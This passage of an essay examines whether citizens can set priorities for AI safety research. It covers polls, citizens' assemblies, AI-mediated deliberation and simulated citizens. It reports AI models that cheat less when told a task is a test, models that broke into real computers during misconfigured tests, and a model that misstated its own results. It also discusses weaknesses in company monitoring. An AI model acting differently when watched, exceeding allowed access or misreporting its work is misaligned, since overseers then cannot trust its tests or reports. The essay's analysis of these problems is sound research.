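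Participants also gave fairly high scores to two statements about studying harms after a model's release, which came 22nd and 33rd out of 136. Researchers can study these harms only if they know what people use the models for, so the organisers asked companies to share usage data. Most of the other findings require action more than research. Legislators can regulate without a new experiment, and a company can publish figures to show that it enforces its rules against misuse.

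These results give the foundation's trustees, who are choosing between chatbot dependence and loss of control, a reason to look harder at overreliance but not a reason to take money from another problem. The participants heard no experts, read no briefing and did not discuss the statements with one another before voting. In Kitcher's terms, their preferences were almost entirely untutored. Nobody told them how likely each harm was or whether research could reduce it.

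### Chatbots' manners and AI's dangers

Most later exercises have asked how AI should behave. Meta commissioned the largest of the early ones from Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, and Chang, Ciesla and colleagues published the results in April 2024 in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. The forum brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who met by video in 166 small groups, questioned panels of competing experts and gave their opinions before and after deliberating. Each country also had a control group that did not deliberate, so the organisers could separate the effect of the discussion from any general change in opinion.

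The participants considered whether chatbots should remember past conversations, seem human or act as romantic partners. According to Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the lab, they became more positive about AI, especially those who had known little about it. So information does not necessarily make people more afraid. But these questions were about product features, and a similar discussion of biological weapons might have had the opposite effect.

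For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of sensitive requests. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's published rules for its models, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it most about political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected a few as impractical or contrary to its principles. Choosing a research agenda consists largely of trading one principle against another, but OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each answer in isolation and did not have to make such trade-offs.

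*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) went beyond collecting opinions and used the public's input to train a language model. In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States discussed how they would like to use AI agents, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026). Microsoft, PayPal and several other companies took part. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* announced that the organisers of the 2023 exercise were joining this effort and also asking people around the world about agents. Companies can use such answers to change a product within weeks. It is less clear which of them would pay for public advice that their safety teams should work on something else.

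Public and academic bodies have come closer to asking about risks. In the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland drew up 20 proposals, mainly about privacy, transparency and human control. Recruitment started from 7,000 addresses that the Federal Statistical Office had drawn at random, and 734 residents answered a separate survey. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers an October 2025 meeting where 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people. Both groups considered what governments should do about dangers from AI, but their task was to advise on rules. Supporting a rule doesn't necessarily mean supporting research on the same subject, since someone may want strict limits on facial recognition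 without wanting more studies of it.

There seems to be no published case of citizens allocating real money for AI safety research. The closest is an experiment at Google DeepMind with an imaginary budget. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to divide the whole budget among four priorities within a topic. For deepfakes, the priorities were better detection tools, public education, punishment for people who post deepfakes, and a right to have them removed. Only the detection tools would require much technical research. Participants could not move money between topics, such as from deepfakes to biological weapons. The six topics did not include loss of control.

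Even so, the experiment shows that ordinary people can do this kind of task and that discussion affects their answers. After a text discussion with four AI agents playing other citizens, participants changed their allocations by an average of 15.4 percentage points. A research funder could adapt the method by asking participants to allocate money among risks instead of priorities within one topic, replacing the AI agents with people, and adding experts' estimates of what the money would achieve.

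### What the polls measure

Polls reach far more people than assemblies do, and recent ones in the United States agree that more people feel negative than positive about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for Our World in Data. He included only surveys that chose their respondents at random, because polls that anyone can join are sometimes badly wrong. In one open poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but the Pew Research Center found 3% when it asked a random sample the same question.

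In all five surveys, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one, though the size of the gap depended on the wording. When the Pew Research Center (2026) offered a middle answer in June 2026, 52% of people were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, and 9% were more excited than concerned, down from 18%. Another 37% were equally concerned and excited. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026). In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, which fits the wish for governance in 2023.

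American opinion does not represent everyone affected by AI safety research. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup polled 37 countries and found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of them. A research agenda based only on American opinion could seem too pessimistic to people elsewhere, although people can like a technology and still want researchers to make it safer.

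In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were either very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%). Other pollsters have asked about similar fears in different words and found much smaller percentages. YouGov asked about the danger that a technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, an American magazine.

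| Source of the figure | View | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, in Roser | Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Jain | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Jain | AI is one of the two most important issues | 6% |

These answers are compatible, because a person who thinks there is a one-in-50 chance that AI will kill everyone has good reason to be very concerned even though she thinks it unlikely. The 73% figure shows that most Americans take the possibility seriously enough to say they worry about it, not that they expect it to happen. A politician who funded research on it would therefore be responding to a widely shared concern.

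### Why worry is not a research priority

In Jain's survey, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but more than nine in ten of them (25% of all voters surveyed) left AI out of their top two issues. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see it in their own lives. Some of them may also doubt that voting can do anything about it.

These voters may still want some research on extinction. They were naming the political issues that mattered most to them, and AI competes with prices, health care and much else. A voter can care most about the cost of living and also want one research dollar in a hundred to go to preventing catastrophes. Probably very few Americans would put asteroids among their top two issues, yet most participants in NASA's forums wanted a new space telescope to look for them.

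High levels of worry are just as hard to turn into a budget. According to YouGov, 84% of Americans are concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about its effect on privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance. A respondent can be very concerned about all four because she doesn't have to choose among them. If she had $100 to divide among them, giving more to one would leave less for the others.

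She might also want something other than research for the problem that worries her most. Suppose she worries more about privacy than about AI systems that resist correction, but thinks privacy mainly needs a law. Legislators already know how to write one, while nobody yet knows how to control a system more capable than its makers. She could then reasonably spend $10 of her $100 on privacy research and $90 on control, although a pollster would record privacy as her greater worry. Worry reflects, at best, how bad and how likely a person thinks a harm is. It doesn't measure how tractable the problem is, and respondents have seldom heard how much work it already receives.

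Timing is another reason for caution. Jain and his colleagues expect opinion to move quickly once a danger becomes real, and one of them fears that only a crisis will make voters care. Although a government can pass an emergency law in a month, it can't get ten years of research done that quickly. A research agenda that followed the public's most pressing concerns would therefore tend to start work on a new danger too late.

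### The public and the experts

In 2024, Pew asked the American public and AI experts the same questions. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited about AI and 11% were more excited than concerned. Among the experts, 15% were more concerned and 47% more excited. Pew found its experts through AI conferences, so many of them had chosen to spend their careers on the technology, and their optimism is not surprising. It doesn't show that the public is misinformed, because the experts are more likely to gain from AI as well as knowing more about it.

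The survey also shows how little pollsters can ask. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that her team asks the general public only about broad attitudes and avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias". On some questions, about a fifth of respondents say they are not sure. Pew could compare how the two groups feel about AI, but telephone and web surveys are poorly suited to comparing their views on interpretability research.

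YouGov found that 43% of people who have worked in the technology industry worry about a technology ending the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. The group includes people in sales and accounts as well as engineers, so this is a rough test of whether fear of extinction comes from unfamiliarity with computers, but the result doesn't support that idea.

The best available comparison of public and expert priorities is between the 2023 exercise and the later Delphi study of experts. Their methods and dates differ, so only large differences in the results are informative. Overreliance featured in the public's favourite statement but came near the bottom of the experts' severity ratings. It ranked higher among the experts' own worries, so the gap may be partly because the severity scale doesn't capture a slow loss of skill well. Both groups ranked misuse highly, but a funder who looked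 only at that word would overestimate how much they agree. Many of the public's statements were about disinformation and hate speech, while the experts' leading worry was weapons and cyberattacks.

The public and the experts had more similar views on institutions. The public wanted oversight and governance, which fits the experts' concern about concentrated power and races between developers. Both groups would probably want a wider agenda than the technical one in the Singapore Consensus.

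### AI mediators and simulated citizens

Several people want public deliberation on AI to become larger and more regular. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* supports a permanent citizens' assembly for the United Kingdom. Davies's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out five options for including people around the world, one of which is to have citizens review AI summits and scientific reports. That option would suit research priorities well, since citizens could read a document like the Singapore Consensus and identify what it leaves out. But assemblies are slow and expensive, and they rarely have more than 200 members. Some researchers hope that AI can remove these limits.

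One approach uses AI to mediate between people. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to find common ground and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and another model predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings like votes in an election and shows the group the winning statements. People rank these, write criticisms of the top-ranked one, and vote on revised versions. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

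In experiments, participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups became less divided. The machine at first weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but after participants submitted criticisms, it gave minority opinions more than their proportional share. The software's designers therefore influence how much a minority counts, whether one sees the extra weight as a fault or a protection.

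A machine that looks for common ground has a weakness as a tool for setting priorities, because people can often agree on a statement by avoiding the choice. Anthis and colleagues ran into this problem in 1,000 discussions between AI agents about rules for groups of AI systems. The agents were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended as early as the rules allowed, and 916 of the 1,000 policies required human approval for some kinds of action. The researchers switched to budgets because a budget forces people to give something up.

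Anthis and colleagues also tested a more ambitious system, in which an AI agent interviews a person and then argues on their behalf in a discussion with other people's agents. An agent could attend hundreds of discussions, and it might consider technical or confidential material that companies would not show to the public, which includes much of the evidence about AI risks. But if an agent changed its position because of a secret document, the citizen it represented would have to take the reason on trust, and the company that owned the document might also have supplied the agent.

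To find out what gives an agent influence, the researchers ran about 6,000 discussions in which AI models also played the citizens. Agents had more influence over the final budget if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, spoke later or asked for specific percentages. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those based on Mistral Large had the least.

In a second set of 6,000 discussions, which used only Google's models, the final budget scored 75.0 out of 100 for how well it matched a simulated citizen's wishes when her agent took part and 68.8 when it did not, a difference of about 6.2 points. Every ten extra words per message added 0.36 points. An agent that wrote 100 words at a time instead of five would gain about 3.4 points, more than half the benefit of having an agent. In a real process, people who knew how to instruct their agents could win a larger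 share of the budget without having better arguments. Strict length limits and a random speaking order would help, but they would not stop people from telling their agents to be stubborn.

The 746 human participants tried three methods and rated their satisfaction with each from 1 to 10. The average was 7.6 for joining the discussion themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for being interviewed by a single AI model that then wrote the budget alone. Most felt that their agents had represented them accurately, though one said their agent "was steamrolled". About 80% were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a system. Because participants who joined the discussion themselves were talking with AI agents, the experiment cannot show how they would have rated a discussion with other people.

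Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should help citizens deliberate without doing it for them. They accept using AI to summarise thousands of comments, translate between languages and keep a debate civil. But they think the main benefits of deliberation, such as changing one's mind and having to justify oneself to others, require people to take part themselves. They also warn that language models lean towards Western values and tend to flatter their users. An agent that flatters the person it represents will not tell her that her priorities make no sense.

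The objection is stronger still when the agent is not based on a real person. A simulated assembly of 100,000 citizens would be cheap and could cover all 140 questions on the Dutch research agenda in an afternoon. Kitcher's standard concerns results, not procedure, so someone who accepts it might welcome such an assembly. But Keren's objection to imagined decisions applies here too, because a simulated vote only predicts what people would have decided, and may predict it badly. Anthis and colleagues do not present their simulated citizens as accurate forecasts of human behaviour, and checking them would require asking real people the same questions.

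Simulations have a more modest use in preparing for a real assembly. Organisers could test a briefing on a few hundred simulated citizens to find confusing passages, or try several wordings of a question to see whether the answers change. If simulated citizens gave 40% of a research budget to loss of control under one wording and 15% under another, the organisers would have good reason to test both wordings on people before relying on either.

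## Whether lay people can judge technically obscure risks

Suppose a public agency asks 101 randomly chosen citizens whether it should spend $10 million on research into AI models that behave differently when they detect a test. Specialists call the ability to detect a test "evaluation awareness". Developers and outside testers judge a model's safety largely by what it does in tests, so a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass them all and cause harm later.

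A small experiment illustrates what the citizens would be considering. In November 2026, a researcher who writes online as peralice reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* on how often two of Anthropic's models cheated on a task that offered an easy way to do so. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of its attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions opened by saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds, a tester who labelled the task as a test would have seen Fable 5.2 cheat only about a fifth as often as it did without the label.

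Like the foundation's trustees, the citizens have to judge how severe, likely and tractable each risk is. Someone should also check whether the specialists have overlooked a problem and, a year or two later, whether the agency kept to the values the citizens set. A lay person can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another.

### Weighing the harms

Lay people can judge how bad it is when an AI model breaks into a stranger's computer, even if they don't understand how it got in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which misconfigured tests let its Claude models do this, although the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. Citizens can consider what this meant for the owners of those systems and compare it with the harm a lonely teenager suffers from a chatbot, which the same $10 million might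 help to reduce.

The public has helped settle trade-offs like these in medicine. Tessler and colleagues recount how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, the system considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life they could expect to gain. Critics thought this might be unfair to healthy older people and paid too little attention to urgency. After public consultations and many rounds of feedback, a new formula weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups praised it. But the process took 20 years, and many of those consulted were patients who knew what waiting for a kidney was like. A random panel would have no comparable experience of evaluation awareness.

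Deliberation changed people's priorities a great deal in Google DeepMind's experiment with imaginary budgets. The participants may have learned something, or their first answers may have been close to guesses. An agency could distinguish these explanations by asking the same people again a month later and by asking a second panel. If the two panels gave the priorities similar weights and kept to them, the agency would have a reasonable basis for a multi-year research programme.

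### Estimating risk and tractability

Lay people can understand a figure such as 34 cheating attempts in 100, and can ask how many different tasks the researcher tried, which in peralice's comparison was one. Estimating the chance of a serious accident from such a figure is much harder, because that chance depends on how developers train the models, where customers use them and what other safeguards might catch a failure.

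Specialists also find technically obscure risks hard to judge. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that the science of loss-of-control risk is nascent and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to do well on the tests.

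Experiments on deliberation show that lay people can learn, but seldom show that they can estimate an unknown risk. In 1994, about 300 people spent a weekend discussing crime at Britain's first deliberative poll. Afterwards they answered more factual questions correctly, and fewer of them thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective remedy. But such a quiz mainly measures whether people have absorbed what the organisers consider true, so if the briefing were wrong, the participants who had learned it best would score highest.

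The same caution applies to changes of opinion. The organisers of Meta's forum on chatbots could show that deliberation had changed people's minds, but not that the new opinions were more accurate. The groups that used Google DeepMind's AI mediator became less divided, but people can also converge on a mistake. At NASA's forums, participants sensibly gave more support to a nuclear launch as the probability of an asteroid impact rose, but the organisers had supplied the probabilities.

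Judging tractability takes even more specialist knowledge. If one team proposed to remove every sign that a task is a test, the citizens would need to know which clues the models use and whether training on more realistic tests would teach them to notice subtler ones. Another team might want to study models during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the reasons that testing a nearly finished model is not enough, and recommends placing outside testers inside companies with the same access as employees. If that is right, $10 million given to academics without such access might achieve little. Apollo Research was itself taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so the citizens should also hear from someone who would not get the work.

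They could still make the specialists' estimates more useful by asking each team to write down what it expected to achieve in two years and what result would count as failure. The agency could then compare these forecasts with the results. The comparison would come too late for the first grant, but it would start a track record that the agency could use for the second.

### One briefing for 101 people

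A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 seems to offer a way round individual ignorance. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each person independently has the same chance p of choosing correctly. If p is above one half, a majority vote is more likely to be right than any single voter, and it becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. For 101 people,

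chance of a correct majority = the sum, for k from 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k),

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 101. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, because voting magnifies a tendency to error as strongly as a tendency to truth.

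The theorem can apply to a question such as whether the research will produce a better test within two years. It can apply to whether evaluation awareness matters more than chatbot dependence only if that question also has a correct answer that people tend to recognise.

The members of a citizens' panel are not independent either, because they all learn about the subject from the same tutors. Suppose they rely on one briefing that has a 70% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each member has an 80% chance of answering correctly. If it is unsound, each has a 30% chance. The average accuracy of a member is then

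0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65.

If 101 people with this accuracy made independent errors, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. But because they share a briefing, the majority is almost always right when the briefing is sound and almost always wrong when it is not, so it is right only about 70% of the time, barely better than one member deciding alone. On technical questions, the panel's accuracy therefore depends mainly on who briefs it. Recruiting another 900 citizens would not help, whereas a briefing with a 90% chance of being sound would raise the majority's accuracy to about 90%.

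One remedy is to use several tutors. Suppose 99 citizens form three groups of 33, each briefed by a different tutor, and each briefing independently has a 70% chance of being sound. If the citizens then vote together, the majority is right about 83% of the time. The improvement disappears if all three tutors rely on the same study, because their briefings will then be sound or unsound together.

Finding independent tutors may be hard in a small field where one donor has supplied most of the philanthropic money. One alternative to a company's own scientists is METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that it is not, partly because METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges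 points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. Friendship doesn't make a reviewer wrong, and METR deserves credit for the disclosure, but a panel that heard only from METR and Anthropic would hear from two groups that know each other well.

Cross-examination, by contrast, is meant to help members notice when a briefing is unsound, and so to raise their accuracy in those cases above the example's 30%. The next table shows the effect on the panel of 101 if members remain 80% accurate when the briefing is sound.

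| Each member's accuracy if the briefing is unsound | Majority's overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30% | 70% |
| 45% | 75% |
| 50% | 85% |
| 55% | 95% |

Cross-examination helps most when it raises members' accuracy past one half, so a few awkward questions at the end of a long presentation may achieve very little. It can also do harm. If a skilful opponent confused people so that only 45% answered correctly after a sound briefing, the majority's overall accuracy would fall to about 36%, even with the figure in the last row at 55%. To guard against this, organisers could first ask the rival experts to write a joint statement of what they agree on, then limit cross-examination to the points they dispute.

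Some defenders of lay participation, including Cremer and Kemp, rely on Hong and Page's argument for diversity instead of on independence. In Hong and Page's 2004 simulations, a randomly chosen group often beat a group of the best individual problem-solvers, who used similar rules and got stuck in the same places. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that Hong and Page's theorem is close to trivial, because its assumptions guarantee that someone in the diverse group can always improve on a poor answer. She also thought the simulations showed the benefits of randomness, not diversity. Even without her criticism, the model gives little support to a panel whose members may differ in age, income and politics but have all learned about evaluation awareness from the same briefing. Their differences could be more useful for finding problems that the tutors never mentioned.

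### Problems that specialists miss

The strongest recent argument for lay influence on technical matters concerns groups of patients who organised because research on their illness was failing them, rather than randomly chosen citizens. De Canson makes it in *The Epistemic Grounds for Lay Interference in the Conduct of Science*, a 2025 article in Philosophy of Science. De Canson goes further than Kitcher, arguing that some lay people should be able to influence how scientists carry out research as well as what they study, because this would make the findings more accurate. Eigi criticises Kitcher's treatment of experts and local knowledge, and bases an alternative on Longino's philosophy.

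In one of de Canson's two main examples, researchers testing early HIV drugs made participants stop all other medication so that it would not distort the data. Activists objected that AIDS weakens the immune system, so participants could die of infections that the other medicines controlled. They also argued that the results would not apply to ordinary patients, who kept taking those medicines. Researchers resisted at first but eventually changed their methods.

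The other example concerns Long COVID and a related illness, myalgic encephalomyelitis. Several prominent trials measured success by how tired patients felt. Patients replied that their main limitation was the risk of getting much worse after exertion. A woman who rests all day to avoid a relapse may report only moderate fatigue, although she can't walk to the shops. If a treatment let her walk there safely, her fatigue score might hardly change, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the treatment had failed. Researchers, some of them ill themselves, used feedback from thousands of patients to develop a questionnaire about the after-effects of various activities. When de Canson wrote, only one trial for these conditions was using it.

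De Canson explains these successes using Longino's idea that data never settle a scientific question without background assumptions. An organised group can detect a false assumption if it knows how the scientists work and has its own knowledge of the subject. Patients had a strong incentive to read the published methods, and they could compare many people's symptoms to distinguish common features of the illness from one person's experience. In an example from outside medicine, residents of Diamond, a Black community beside a Shell plant in Louisiana, connected short spikes in pollution with breathing problems, while regulators monitored only long-term averages.

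Patients also needed power, because scientists often ignored them. De Canson attributes the AIDS activists' success to collaboration with researchers and public protest that made it embarrassing to refuse them. As a less exhausting method, she proposes that journals and funders appoint lay critics as reviewers who could block the funding or publication of a flawed study. She would exclude groups that don't share the basic standards of science, such as some anti-vaccination campaigners, and groups that neglect part of their own community. Editors could disregard comments that went beyond the reviewers' collective experience.

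These conditions make the proposal safer, but they would also let editors and funders decide which of their critics were competent. In both main examples the patients were right, and her definition of lay scientists excludes AIDS denialists, who also had experience of the illness. The argument therefore shows that organised lay critics can find errors specialists have missed, but not how often a group that seems to meet her conditions will be right.

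Evaluation awareness undermines an important background assumption of AI testing, that a model behaves in use much as it does in a test. People who use a model for hours every day could help to check this. Programmers, for instance, might notice that it invents results in ordinary work although it rarely does so in published tests. One programmer's complaint would be weak evidence, but thousands of comparable reports could show that something was wrong. Such users would have the independent knowledge that de Canson requires, but they would often lack the required knowledge of methods, because AI companies publish much less about theirs than medical researchers do. Randomly chosen citizens would usually lack both kinds of knowledge. For this task, an agency would do better to invite organised groups of users and affected people to address the panel than to expect the panel to find the gaps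 itself.

### Checking whether officials kept to agreed values

In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (August 2026), Xiyue proposed a division of labour for AI research, incidents and regulation. An assembly would first say what society values and how much risk it will accept. Specialists would diagnose technical failures, because this requires speed and expert knowledge and some of the information might be dangerous to share. Officials would respond to emergencies within limits that citizens had set in advance. Afterwards, an assembly would review whether the officials had acted legitimately.

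A citizens' panel considering research on evaluation awareness might decide that a false assurance of safety is worse than a false alarm. It could ask the funding agency to prefer projects that help testers avoid false assurances, and to explain any exception. Two years later, another panel could read the list of grants and the explanations. Its members would not need to know how each project worked, though a technical adviser would help them recognise nonsensical explanations. The instruction must be specific enough for the later panel to tell whether the agency followed it. "Support trustworthy AI" would be too vague, because officials could say that almost any grant complied.

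Xiyue cites France's Citizens' Convention for Climate as evidence that assemblies can turn a broad objective into concrete proposals. The convention also shows that assemblies can later judge what was done with those proposals. Its members met again in February 2021 and gave the government poor marks for its handling of them. The members had a clear standard to apply, but they were judging what had happened to their own ideas. A second panel that had not written the proposals would be more impartial.

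Organizations that prepare for outside scrutiny can find their mistakes before the scrutiny begins. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three of its four incidents. It found the transcripts that revealed the fourth while assembling material for METR. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. No panel, lay or expert, could read that many, but a panel could ask whether the company had made the search it promised, who had checked a sample of the results, and why it had relied on its own model to review the rest.

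### Difficulty and secrecy

Some facts about AI risk are obscure because they are hard to understand, and others because somebody is withholding them. A good tutor can help with the first kind. She can explain in ten minutes why a fall in cheating from 34% to 7% matters, and peralice's experiment needed no confidential information. But teaching cannot reveal what is in documents that citizens are not allowed to see.

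METR's work shows how far secrecy limits specialists too. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. They relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

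Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but mainly because its models had limited abilities, not because of its safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even citizens who read the public version carefully could therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

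More access to evidence solves only part of the problem, because even experts can find the evidence hard to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators saw extensive non-public data, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say which of them depended on redacted evidence. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic had seen the evidence and were still very uncertain how to interpret it, so publishing all of it would not have removed that difficulty.

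Companies can have good reasons to withhold information. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the pilot report's redactions justified on balance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a later document. Anthropic had removed five passages from its public version, but the reviewers could read them. Some information is hazardous in itself, such as instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. Information about evaluation awareness poses a subtler hazard, because a detailed public list of the clues that reveal a test would help testers but could also end up in the text that developers use to train later models.

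Citizens seldom need the most sensitive details to choose a research priority. They can decide whether to fund better screening of synthetic DNA without seeing a recipe for a virus, and they can discuss evaluation awareness without seeing the list of clues that models use to recognize a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) publicly lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, which gives citizens a reason to consider funding research on it.

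Secrecy matters more when the likelihood of harm depends on confidential evidence. A panel could put the same written questions to two reviewers who had seen the evidence, and ask each whether the redacted material made the danger look greater or smaller. The panel would have to trust their answers, as it trusts its tutors on technical points. But its members could not check any of the reviewers' reasoning, so it would be even more important that someone other than the company chose at least one of them.

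### When the experts disagree

Disagreement among experts seems to strengthen the case for lay judgement, since citizens have no consensus to defer to, but it also makes their job harder. If specialists who have spent years on evaluation awareness can't agree how dangerous it is, a person who first heard of it a day earlier is unlikely to settle the matter.

Sometimes citizens don't have to settle it. Suppose the $10 million programme would remove a tenth of the risk of a particular disaster, which the panel considers as bad as losing $5 billion. The programme is worth its cost if

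probability × 0.1 × $5 billion > $10 million,

which means a probability above 2%. One expert says 5% and another says 30%. They disagree by a factor of six, but the panel should fund the research whichever of them is right, provided that no other use of the money would do more good. If the panel considered the disaster only as bad as losing $1 billion, the threshold would be 10%, and the decision would depend on which expert it believed. The citizens' values thus determine whether the technical disagreement matters.

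A dispute between experts may also contain a question that isn't technical. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks from automated AI research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A lay panel could add little on the factual question of how fast research was moving, but how much evidence should trigger a warning is partly a question of values, on which neither METR nor Anthropic has special authority.

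Expert disagreement therefore gives lay people a stronger claim to decide how cautious to be, but a weaker claim to estimate the risk. If a panel voted 60 to 41 for the 30% estimate, the vote would not make that estimate more likely to be true. The panel would do better to keep both estimates and look for a decision it could defend under either.

### Where facts and values mix

All of this assumes that the specialists' questions can be separated from the citizens', and critics of such divisions of labour doubt that this can be done cleanly. Even a cheating rate involves judgements about what matters. In a broader set of tests, peralice at first thought that the graders had wrongly marked some of Fable 5.2's answers as cheating. A closer look showed that the model had described its solutions with numbers slightly different from those in its code, and that the differences were large enough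 to matter. Specialists have to decide which misstatements count before citizens see a percentage in their briefing.

The trials for Long COVID raise the same problem. The choice of a fatigue scale determined which improvements in a patient's life would count as success, though it looked like a technical detail. De Canson does not assume a sharp line between values that help science find the truth and other values, but she insists that the patients corrected an error about their illness as well as expressing a preference. A rule that lay people may speak only about values would have excluded that correction, which was the patients' most useful contribution.

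The objection also applies in the other direction, because a citizen's weight for a harm partly reflects her beliefs about what would happen. She may give evaluation awareness a low weight because she assumes that a company would notice a misbehaving model within hours and switch it off. If a tutor tells her that noticing might take months, she could raise the weight without changing her values. Specialists who treated her first answer as purely a statement of values would be acting on a factual mistake.

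The division can still be useful without a clean boundary. A programmer is the right person to check whether the number in the code differs from the one the model reported, and a panel can judge how much such a misstatement matters. Where the two questions are hard to separate, specialists can report results under more than one definition. In a hypothetical case, a model cheats in 12% of attempts under a strict definition and 30% under a loose one. If the panel would fund the research at 12%, it needn't choose between the definitions, but if it would fund it only at 30%, its members need to discuss what they mean by cheating before they vote.

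Specialists will not always notice that they have made such a choice. An agency could ask two or three panel members to attend the technical group's meetings and report these choices to the rest of the panel. Xiyue's proposal would then require regular contact between citizens and specialists as well as a final review. The members who attended would gradually become less typical of the public as they learned the specialists' language and habits, so the agency would have to replace them from time to time and brief their successors from the beginning.
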